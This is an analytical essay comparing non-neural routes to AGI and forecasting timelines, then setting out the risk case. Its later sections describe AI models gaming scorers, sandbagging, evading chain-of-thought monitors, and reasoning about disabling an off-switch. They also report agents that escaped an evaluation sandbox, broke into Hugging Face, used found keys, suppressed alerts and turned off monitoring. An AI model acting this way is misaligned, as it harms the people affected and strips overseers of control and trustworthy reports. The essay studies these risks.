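Most of the knowledge Cyc needs is too obvious for anyone to print. Lenat (1995) gives the example that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. He expected that people would have to enter such facts only at first. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) says he predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn by reading and run its own experiments. That never happened, despite 40 years, 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Liu, in *Cyc*, finds no evidence that the system has general intelligence.

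A defender could reply that $200 million over 40 years is tiny compared with current spending on neural networks. But the rules also cause trouble, because a rule such as "people love their children" has exceptions, and a language rich enough to express all such exceptions makes the engine very slow. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge this trade-off in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), though they say Cyc found ways around it. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling thinks that turning common sense into mathematics is "almost surely a bad idea".

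Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing. Cyc inferred that two people knew each other from an organisational chart showing that they had once sat next to each other. But no public test shows how far Cyc is behind a language model. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's closed, proprietary design may be one reason it had little influence on other researchers.

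By 2023 Lenat himself wanted to combine Cyc with language models. When he and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate an English question into Cyc's language, its translation looked right but treated a date as the thing touching a blue object. Current models write formal languages far better, so they could probably do much of the work that took Cyc's staff decades. The resulting system would be a hybrid that got its knowledge from a neural network.

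### Searching for programs

Program synthesis has a computer find the rules. A person supplies examples, and the computer tries short programs until one fits them all. Suppose 2 should become 5 and 3 should become 7, and the only operations are "add 1" and "double". Neither operation works alone, but doubling and then adding 1 fits both examples. The same program also works on numbers outside the examples, such as a million.

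However, the number of possible programs grows quickly with their length. With 100 operations there are 10^20 programs of ten steps, so blind search finds only short ones. On the first ARC puzzles, the program that searched hand-written grid operations eventually fell far behind language models. Chollet proposes having a neural network suggest which programs to try.

Evolutionary search scores a population of candidates, which can be programs or the weights of a neural network, then keeps the best, alters them at random and repeats. OpenAI researchers showed in 2017 that evolution could train networks to play Atari games about as well as a standard form of reinforcement learning, but it needed three to ten times as much data on most of the games. Backpropagation calculates the slope for every weight at once, whereas testing an altered copy gives only a single score.

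More recent systems replace random changes with a language model's suggestions. In DeepMind's FunSearch, a language model writes new versions of the best programs so far, and an automatic evaluator scores them. This makes evolutionary search far more efficient, but these systems cannot work without the language model.

### Probabilistic models and active inference

A probabilistic system keeps several hypotheses and revises their probabilities as evidence arrives. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 20% chance that a door is locked. It pushes and the door stays shut, which always happens with a locked door and 10% of the time with an unlocked one that sticks. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the door is locked becomes

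(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71%.

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, extends this to choosing actions. The system selects actions that it predicts will lead to its preferred outcomes or reduce its uncertainty. For example, the robot might look at the lock before fetching a key.

Such systems can learn from very little data. In 2015, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum tested one by showing it a single example of an unfamiliar handwritten character and asking it to pick out another drawing of the same character from 20 candidates. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 8% for the best neural network in the comparison. Later networks caught up when trained on more characters. In 2025 the company Verses reported that AXIOM, an active-inference system that doesn't use gradient descent, had learned simple arcade games within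 10,000 moves.

Nothing comparable exists for conversation or programming. A rich scene has too many possible explanations to update one by one, so researchers either restrict them by hand or use a neural network to approximate the calculation. GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, judges in *Alternative AI* that probabilistic, causal and neurosymbolic approaches have not matched the success of deep learning.

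### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips run a different kind of neural network. Their artificial neurons send a brief spike only when their input passes a threshold, as living neurons do. The chips store each neuron's weights close to where they use them. Parts of the chip that receive no spikes use little power, which can save a lot of energy.

Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic research machine from 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, a little over 1% of the number in a human brain. Spiking neurons fire at a hard threshold, which gradient descent can't work with, so developers either use a smooth substitute during training or train an ordinary network and then convert it to a spiking one. Spiking networks usually score somewhat lower than the best ordinary networks at recognising images. If neuromorphic hardware did lead to AGI, it would probably be by running neural networks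 more efficiently.

### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would copy an existing mind instead of training a new one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Researchers first record activity in a living brain. After the subject dies, they preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Finally, the researchers run a computer model of the wiring, with settings adjusted to match the recordings, and connect it to a robotic or simulated body.

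An emulation has to reproduce the processes that cause the behaviour, not just the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would contain the memory or report that it was missing.

By September 2025, no animal had been through the whole procedure:

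| Animal | Wiring | Neurons recorded together | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | Complete | About half | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | Imaged; tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Some eye movements and swimming responses |
| Fruit fly | Complete | Tens of thousands | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About a million, or 1% | Parts of the cortex |
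| Human | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Very small samples | Simplified tests of scale |

The cost of tracing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first roundworm to about $100 for zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, tracing a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and tracing the 86 billion in a human brain $8.6 trillion. The images of a human brain would also fill at least 2 zettabytes (two billion terabytes) before compression.

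Recording brain activity may be harder to scale than mapping brain structure, because mapping can be done over years on preserved tissue, while recording requires a living brain. No known method could record every neuron in a mammal's brain, so researchers would have to infer how neurons behave from their structure, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

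An emulation isn't a neural network in the usual sense, because its connections are measured rather than learned through training. But neural networks already do much of the tracing, and better ones would speed up the remaining work, so emulation is unlikely to reach AGI before neural networks do.

### A network proposes and a checker decides

The most successful hybrids prove theorems. Their symbolic half is usually Lean, a language in which people or programs write proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof is a sequence of elementary steps (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). After each step Lean lists the goals that remain, and the proof is finished when there are none. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that closes any goal without proving it, so a finished proof can't contain it.

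*Aristotle* (2025), a paper by the company Harmonic about its prover of that name, illustrates the search with a small theorem. If P is true and at least one of Q and R is true, then either P and Q are both true or P and R are. A search for the proof might go like this:

1. The network proposes splitting the assumption. Lean accepts and lists "P" and "Q or R" as separate facts.
2. The network proposes considering Q and R separately. Lean creates two goals, one to prove the conclusion from P and Q, and one to prove it from P and R.
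3. For the first goal, the network tries to use R. Lean rejects this because R isn't one of the known facts.
4. The network proposes proving the second half of the conclusion, "P and R". Lean accepts the step because it is legal, but P and Q don't imply R, so the attempt gets stuck.
5. The search backs up and tries the first half, "P and Q". Both are known, and Lean closes the goal.
6. The other goal follows in the same way from P and R. No goals remain, and the theorem is proved.

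Lean catches the invalid use of R immediately, but it can't tell that trying to prove "P and R" from P and Q is a waste of time. The network therefore also estimates how promising each position is. A common rule gives each possible step the score

V + c × p × √N / (1 + n).

V is the average estimate for the step so far, and p is how strongly the network favours it. N counts all attempts from this position, n counts the attempts at this step, and c is a constant that controls how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and the program has tried one step, which has V = 0.2 and p = 0.6, eight times. It has never tried another step, which has V = 0 and p = 0.3. The first scores 0.39 and the second 0.85, so the program tries the second next.

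Aristotle uses a variant of this rule. When a step creates several goals, it works on the hardest-looking one first, since a failure there makes the others irrelevant. It also tries to disprove goals so it can abandon false ones. Harmonic then trains the network on the proofs the search finds, so Lean's checks improve the network's later suggestions.

Google DeepMind (2024) reported that its AlphaProof and a geometry program together scored 28 of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. Aristotle solved five of the six problems the following year, which is gold-medal standard. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two Lean provers that solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam contest for undergraduates.

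Tsoukalas and colleagues moved on to unsolved problems, and their system, AlphaProof Nexus, solved 9 of 353 posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. One concerns the sums formed by adding a number written with only 0s and 1s in base 3 to a number written with only 0s and 1s in base 4. The question was whether these sums always make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers, however far one counts, and the answer is no. In one run, AlphaProof got stuck on a large goal until a language model broke it into smaller ones, all of which AlphaProof then proved.

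### Who gets the credit

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits both parts of such systems, because the neural network guides the search and the symbolic part guarantees that the result is valid. Removing each part in turn is one way to test this.

Elaborate search matters less than it seemed. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) questioned whether searching step by step was necessary, and reported no known systematic comparison with writing whole proofs at once. Two years later, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that a basic agent, in which a language model revised its proof in response to Lean's error messages, could solve all nine of the Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

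In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) compared the approaches on 492 unsolved conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. The full AlphaProof Nexus, which evolves a population of partial proofs, had solved 44, or 9%. Claude Opus 4.8, with little more than a text editor and a command line, solved 147, or 30%, at a similar cost per solution. Opus was about three months newer than the language model in Nexus, which may explain part of the difference.

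*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) removed that difference by using the same language model. On five Erdős problems, its simple loop did better than the full Nexus at the same cost. On another set of 100 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78 in the simple loop, compared with 50 for AlphaProof. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model, also solved 50, at an estimated cost of 30 cents or less per problem.

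Networks can also find proofs without the checker. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad with solutions in ordinary language. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers considered the result good enough for the strongest journals.

But without a checker, someone has to find the mistakes. In the failed attempts that Tsoukalas and colleagues examined, their system often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem. It also relied on "established results" that don't exist. Lean accepted neither as a finished proof.

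Symbolic methods can achieve a good deal alone in a narrow field. Yuclid, Harmonic's geometry engine, solves 17 of a standard set of 30 Olympiad problems in under half a second by applying fixed rules. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 by adding a neural network that suggests extra points and lines. Adding symbolic methods can also reduce the data a neural network needs. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, told *Nature* that a neural network alone would need 700,000 examples to answer questions about the positions of objects with 99% accuracy. Her hybrid system needed a tenth as many.

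In theorem proving, the network is mostly responsible for finding proofs, while the checker makes them reliable. Good access to the checker also matters. Moalla and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in an older loop but better in their own, which used Lean more efficiently.

This success is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because few tasks have a checker like Lean. No program can certify a business plan or a diagnosis the way Lean certifies a proof. Even in mathematics, a checker can verify only the statement it is given. Moalla and colleagues' system "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians know to be true, because the formal version omitted a hypothesis.

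### Rivals, hybrids and other networks

In this table, a true rival is an approach that could in principle reach AGI without a trained neural network, and a hybrid is an approach that depends on one for part of its work.

| Route | Type | Comparison with leading networks |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written knowledge (Cyc) | True rival | No public comparison |
| Blind program search | True rival | 20% against 98% on the first ARC puzzles |
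| Probabilistic models and active inference | True rival, or hybrid if a network does the approximation | Better at learning characters in 2015; nothing comparable in language or programming |
| Evolution guided by a language model | Hybrid | 9% against 30% on the sequence conjectures |
| Network with a proof checker | Hybrid | Uses the leading networks |
| Neuromorphic chips | Different kind of network | Usually somewhat behind in recognising images |
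| Whole brain emulation | True rival, though networks help to build it | No emulation exists to compare |

No approach without neural networks is close to the leading language models across a broad range of tasks. Most of the recent successes came from systems that combine neural networks with symbolic or evolutionary methods, so they don't show that those methods could succeed alone. The comparisons are also unequal because neural networks have had far more funding, as one would expect from Hooker's argument about hardware.

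### Dividing probability among routes

Forecasters also have to allow for a method nobody has thought of, and the field's history gives a rough starting point. Symbolic AI dominated for about 30 years, from the 1950s until the late 1980s. Statistical methods, mostly not neural networks, then led for a little over 20 years, until about 2012. Deep neural networks have now led for 14 years.

Suppose that a leading method lasts 25 years on average and is equally likely to lose its place in any year. The chance that another method has replaced it after t years is then

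1 − e^(−t/25).

The new method might itself be a neural network in the broad sense, as Byrnes's brain-like AGI would be. The last column is based on a 50% chance that it is.

| AGI arrives in | Chance that a new method leads by then | Chance that it isn't a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 15% | 7% |
| 2035 | 30% | 15% |
| 2050 | 62% | 31% |

A forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 might therefore give 70% to systems descended from today's networks, 15% to a new kind of neural network, and 15% to everything else. That last 15% might include 1% for whole brain emulation, 4% for known rivals such as active inference, and 10% for methods not yet invented. The known rivals get little because they have had decades to catch up and have not done so.

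These numbers are illustrative, since two completed periods are a very small sample. The figure for 2030 may be too high, because a new method would need time to develop after its discovery. The transformer, for example, appeared in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. But AI systems that speed up research might find a replacement sooner than people would. The next leading method may also be one that people already know, as neural networks were before 2012.

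### Early and late forecasts

Forecasts that AGI will come soon mostly extrapolate from present systems. In 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

A simple calculation shows why this leads to early dates. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings away. AI would reach a one-year horizon in the summer of 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, and in mid-2030 if it doubles every seven. This assumes that the trend continues far beyond the 16 hours METR can measure reliably, and that no new method is necessary. A system that could do a year of programming also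 wouldn't necessarily count as AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, in 2047. Combining the experts' two figures gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

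Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so difficulty with a single occupation could delay it for years. Forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus also differ by definition. In July 2026, its users expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The latter must also be able to control a robot that can assemble a model car.

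The rest of the disagreement depends partly on whether present methods are enough. Suppose someone gives them a 20% chance of reaching AGI by about 2030, and thinks that otherwise AGI will need a new method. If this person's median date is 2050, they must give the new method only a 37.5% chance of succeeding by then, since 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.375) = 0.5. To justify the late date, this forecaster has to doubt today's networks and also expect their replacement to take much longer than Byrnes's 5 to 25 years. Someone else could reach the same date by expecting neural networks to get to AGI gradually, with no change of method.

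It's unclear from the published medians which of these views the panel holds. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Someone who moved their date for AGI from 2050 to 2030 for that reason should also lower their estimate of the chance that the first AGI isn't a neural network. On the assumptions in the table above, it would fall from 31% to 7%.

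## The argument from risk: opaque systems that improve quickly

If neural networks may reach AGI within a decade or so, it matters a great deal whether anyone can make the result safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that nobody can yet. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue roughly as follows:

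1. Training determines how a neural network behaves, and no programmer writes that behaviour down.
2. Nobody can read a network's goals in its weights or set them by hand.
3. Present models misbehave despite their developers' efforts, so training does not reliably produce the intended goals.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could permanently take power from people, who could not then correct the mistake.
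5. Nobody should therefore build superintelligence until researchers have solved these problems.

Scher and colleagues give reasons to think that alignment is far from guaranteed to succeed, and they consider this enough to justify a halt. They don't claim to prove that alignment is too hard. They want to halt development of superintelligence and of any AGI that could quickly lead to it by automating AI research. Their argument gives no reason to ban a neural network that reads medical scans.

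### What is special about neural networks

Hardly anyone disputes that training determines a network's behaviour. But developers choose the training data and how the network is scored, and these choices have large effects. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra to changes in both.

A capable system with the wrong goals can be dangerous whether or not it is a neural network. Suppose engineers write a planning program entirely by hand and give it the goal of completing as many deliveries as possible. It completes 100 a day, and its operators intend to switch it off in ten days. It will complete 1,000 deliveries if it leaves the switch alone, but could complete 36,500 in a year if it disables the switch. A planner that understood its situation would disable the switch, unless its goal also covered obeying the operators. Most goals give an agent similar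 reasons to stay switched on and to acquire money, computers or influence.

| | Neural network | Hand-written planner | Whole brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its goals | Training | Programmer | The person copied |
| Can people read the goals? | Only in part | Yes | Only in part |
| Could the goals be wrong? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could a very capable one resist being switched off? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

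Engineers can read the hand-written goal before they run the planner, and they might notice that it leaves out the switch. They have much less chance of noticing this with a neural network. But even in a readable system like Cyc, where a person can inspect any of the 30 million rules, nobody could foresee everything that follows from all of them together.

### Looking inside a network

A single unit in a network usually responds to many unrelated things, so its output means little by itself. Researchers in interpretability therefore look for patterns across many units. One method trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list of unit outputs, x, as a sum of patterns:

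x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f measures how strongly it is present. Training penalises every f above zero, so only a few patterns are active at once, and people can often tell what they represent. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found millions of these patterns in one of the company's models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed that pattern's strength at ten times its normal maximum, the model's answers described it as the bridge itself.

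The following year they traced some of the steps between patterns. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated a pattern for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers swapped in the patterns for California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model's account of its own reasoning could be wrong. It described adding two numbers by carrying the one, but inside the network one path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. The researchers got a satisfying explanation from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

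Marks and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested more directly whether people can read a network's goals. They trained a model to have a hidden aim, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The result is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the successful ones found it partly by searching the training data.

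Other results were disappointing. Google DeepMind's researchers reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders detected harmful requests less well than a much simpler method, and they shifted effort away from sparse autoencoders. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the magazine Persuasion that understanding is falling far behind capability. He cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. The number can only be a guess, because nobody has a unit for measuring this, but people who build the models share the general view. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's Pachocki (2026), opens with a section headed "Intellect we don't fully understand".

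The claim that nobody can read or set a network's goals is a little too strong. Scher and colleagues themselves acknowledge that researchers can sometimes identify and activate patterns. The larger problem is that finding some patterns, such as one that represents the Golden Gate Bridge, does not help show that the same network contains no plan to deceive. To show that, researchers would need to account for nearly everything the network computes, and no published method comes close for a leading model.

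### Reading the written reasoning

Developers have relied more on evidence from the chain of thought, the step-by-step text in which a modern language model works on a problem before answering. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so long reasoning has to pass through this text. A person or another program can read it and look for signs of trouble.

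*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out what this kind of monitoring requires. The model must need its written reasoning to solve hard problems, and that reasoning must be readable and match what the network computes. The monitor must also detect harmful behaviour better with the reasoning than from the model's actions alone. If any of these conditions fails, the safeguard is weak or useless.

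In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. This was a good sign, because a model that can't choose what appears in its chain of thought will have trouble hiding a plan there.

Six months later, OpenAI released Astra and reported that the model controlled its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation without being noticed, it succeeded. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage that the testers had requested. OpenAI stressed that most of these results came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Google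 DeepMind has also described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as harder to monitor than earlier ones, though still legible.

The trend seems to result partly from making models more capable. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines two rough indicators of how hard a model is to monitor: how well it can solve problems without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Models with lower perplexity did better without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the writing. The paper concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some tests, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

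Training can also remove evidence of bad behaviour without stopping the behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its chain of thought mentioned an intention to cheat. The model learned to stop mentioning the intention but kept cheating. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly chosen rewards as another cause of this loss of evidence, and attributes the readability of current models to "good fortune rather than inevitability".

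A change in design could do more damage than any of these. In a looped transformer, information passes through the same layers several times before the network writes a token, so the network can do more reasoning without text. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses such loops, though OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until the reasoning became completely opaque. How much loops matter is still uncertain. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes their effect as largely unexplored and sets out to compare looped models with ordinary ones of similar size.

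Still, the chain of thought makes language models easier to inspect than many alternatives. LeCun's design predicts compact numerical descriptions of a scene, which are not in human language. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would learn its own internal concepts from scratch, and a network produced by evolution need not use words at all. A law that stopped language models but allowed these other approaches could therefore make the first AGI harder to inspect. Only systems with explicit rules, such as Cyc, are clearly easier to read, and they are far less capable. The advantage of readable reasoning is a good reason to preserve it while it lasts, but it becomes a weaker defence of language models with each release that relies less on written reasoning.

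### Misbehaviour in 2025 and 2026

Scher and colleagues rely heavily on examples of models cheating and lying. Much of the cheating is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the developer wanted. For example, a model told to write a program that passes certain tests may write one that just stores the expected answers.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce this behaviour even if no one intends it and the model has no goal of deceiving anyone. Suppose honest attempts at a task pass the tests 30% of the time, cheating attempts pass 90% of the time, and at first only one attempt in 100 involves cheating. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to its average score, the ratio of cheating to honest attempts triples every round. It starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 243 to 99 after five rounds, when 71% of attempts involve cheating.

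Developers may be able to reduce cheating by improving the scorer. If it catches two thirds of cheating attempts and gives them zero, the average score across all cheating attempts falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and cheating loses its advantage. With a better scorer, it dies out. But any cheating that survives is the kind the scorer misses, so developers may end up with cheating that is rarer but harder to see.

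Scorers still miss many illegitimate attempts. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful attempts at tasks that take people more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

In July 2026, this kind of problem spread beyond the tests. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of two models in an environment it believed was isolated, but agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently trying mainly to work out how the evaluation scored them. OpenAI has said that monitoring the agents' chains of thought would probably have caught them, but the monitor was not running.

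Two months later, OpenAI disclosed that other agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that one group used developer keys it had found to get data from the Department of Education, and another republished information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. All of this information was public. OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months and said it expected to pause again as AI develops.

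In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes his claim that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents" and the predictable result of a culture that put growth before safety. According to AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also cited OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

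Bonta's account implies that a more careful company could have avoided the incidents. OpenAI's defence is closer to MIRI's argument, since a problem that appears at every laboratory probably comes from how they all train models. Both explanations can be true. Poor isolation and a missing monitor let the agents reach Hugging Face, but their training had favoured beating the scorer, and better isolation would not have changed that.

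There is also evidence that alignment is improving. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks and found that GPT-6.2 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also harder for users to trick into giving forbidden answers. But this is the company's own assessment, and a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than elsewhere. Mowshowitz notes that Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and was more likely to leave obstacles it knew about out of reports on its work. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic employees that some unreleased models have become harder to control in internal tests.

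Outside checks are increasing. In early 2026, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents at these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which agents run autonomously without anyone knowing. A later agreement gives METR and three other organisations deeper access to OpenAI's systems (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). One of them, Goodfire, will analyse models during training.

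These incidents are good evidence that current training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers want. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the agents were mostly trying to succeed at the immediate task, and nobody has shown that they had lasting goals of their own. The incidents also don't show that the failures can't be fixed, though developers tried to prevent them and had strong commercial reasons to succeed.

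### Could people undo a mistake?

So far, people have been able to undo the damage. OpenAI contained its agents, paused training and released a model that did better on its alignment tests. If people can undo the damage from every failure, companies can learn from mistakes as engineers in other fields do.

MIRI replies that this process stops working once a system is much more capable than the people in charge of it. Such a system could copy itself to other computers, conceal its aims until resistance was useless, or gain control of things people depend on. Researchers can test their methods only on weaker systems, whose failures they can recover from, so the first test on a much more capable system would also be the first in which they couldn't recover from a failure. Alignment that works at one level of capability may also fail at the next, because a more capable system has options its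 training never covered.

The main objection is that AI systems may not jump from causing recoverable failures to causing unrecoverable ones. If their capability grows gradually, people will see failures of increasing severity and can use other AI systems to strengthen their defences. But people must notice the failures in time to respond, and the monitoring this requires is getting weaker. Even if growth is gradual, people may still lose control of the systems.

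Nobody can measure the probability that a superintelligence would take over, so people rely on judgement. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance that AI better than people at every task would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%. More than eight billion people are alive, so a 10% chance of extinction means over 800 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but even a 1% chance would be far above the risk regulators accept from nuclear power. Few of these estimates separate neural networks from other routes to superintelligence.

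### AI that speeds up its own development

The opacity of neural networks would matter less if researchers had decades to learn how they work. The argument from pace is that researchers may have only a few years, because AI systems increasingly help build their successors.

A simple model shows why people disagree so much about the result. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. In this runaway case, the times are 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on, and the total never exceeds 60 months, however many generations there are. Now suppose instead that new ideas get harder to find faster than AI's help increases, so each generation takes 10% longer than the last. The tenth then takes 28 months, and progress slows even though AI does more of the work. In reality, limits on chips and electricity would eventually stop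 the runaway case, but AI could improve a great deal first.

The companies' own figures show AI's role in AI research growing rapidly. Campbell (2026) reports that Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By October, the typical OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public release to reach the High level on its scale for AI self-improvement.

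Models that "lead" work are less independent than the word suggests. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reports that people still supervised all of the work. OpenAI's researchers also said that people had supplied most of the central ideas behind its recent models, though this changed somewhat between releases. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), those working on pretraining credited people with every central idea in Astra, but said they developed some of the ideas in GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with the company's coding agent. Others complained that agents lack taste in research and produce poor work that needs close checking.

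Researchers can feel much faster without the whole company speeding up as much. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − s + s/k).

Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that in informal polls some Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up for the whole company. Both figures could be right if the 12-fold gain applied to about 52% of the work. Even if AI did that 52% instantly, the speed-up would be only 2.1-fold, because the remaining work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for computers to run them, would take as long as before. If AI could do 95% of the work instantly, research would go 20 times faster. Progress could therefore look modest for years and then accelerate abruptly as AI took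 over the last human tasks.

METR attributed about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty (Tadepalli's estimate is below half). It also found that the models still worked mainly as assistants. Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. METR's later estimate makes that view less plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the acceleration will cause further acceleration.

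Outsiders have good reason to want better evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the original evidence alone, although later evidence showed that the model could not do research in key areas. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended cutting details from METR's later study of the company's pace, saying they could help others go faster. He may be right, but the estimate of that pace matters a great deal to the case for restriction.

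### Using AI to solve alignment

Developers respond to the argument from pace that automated researchers can also work on safety. OpenAI cites this as one reason for building them. People still do much of the safety work, and documented staff time on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, according to OpenAI's November report.

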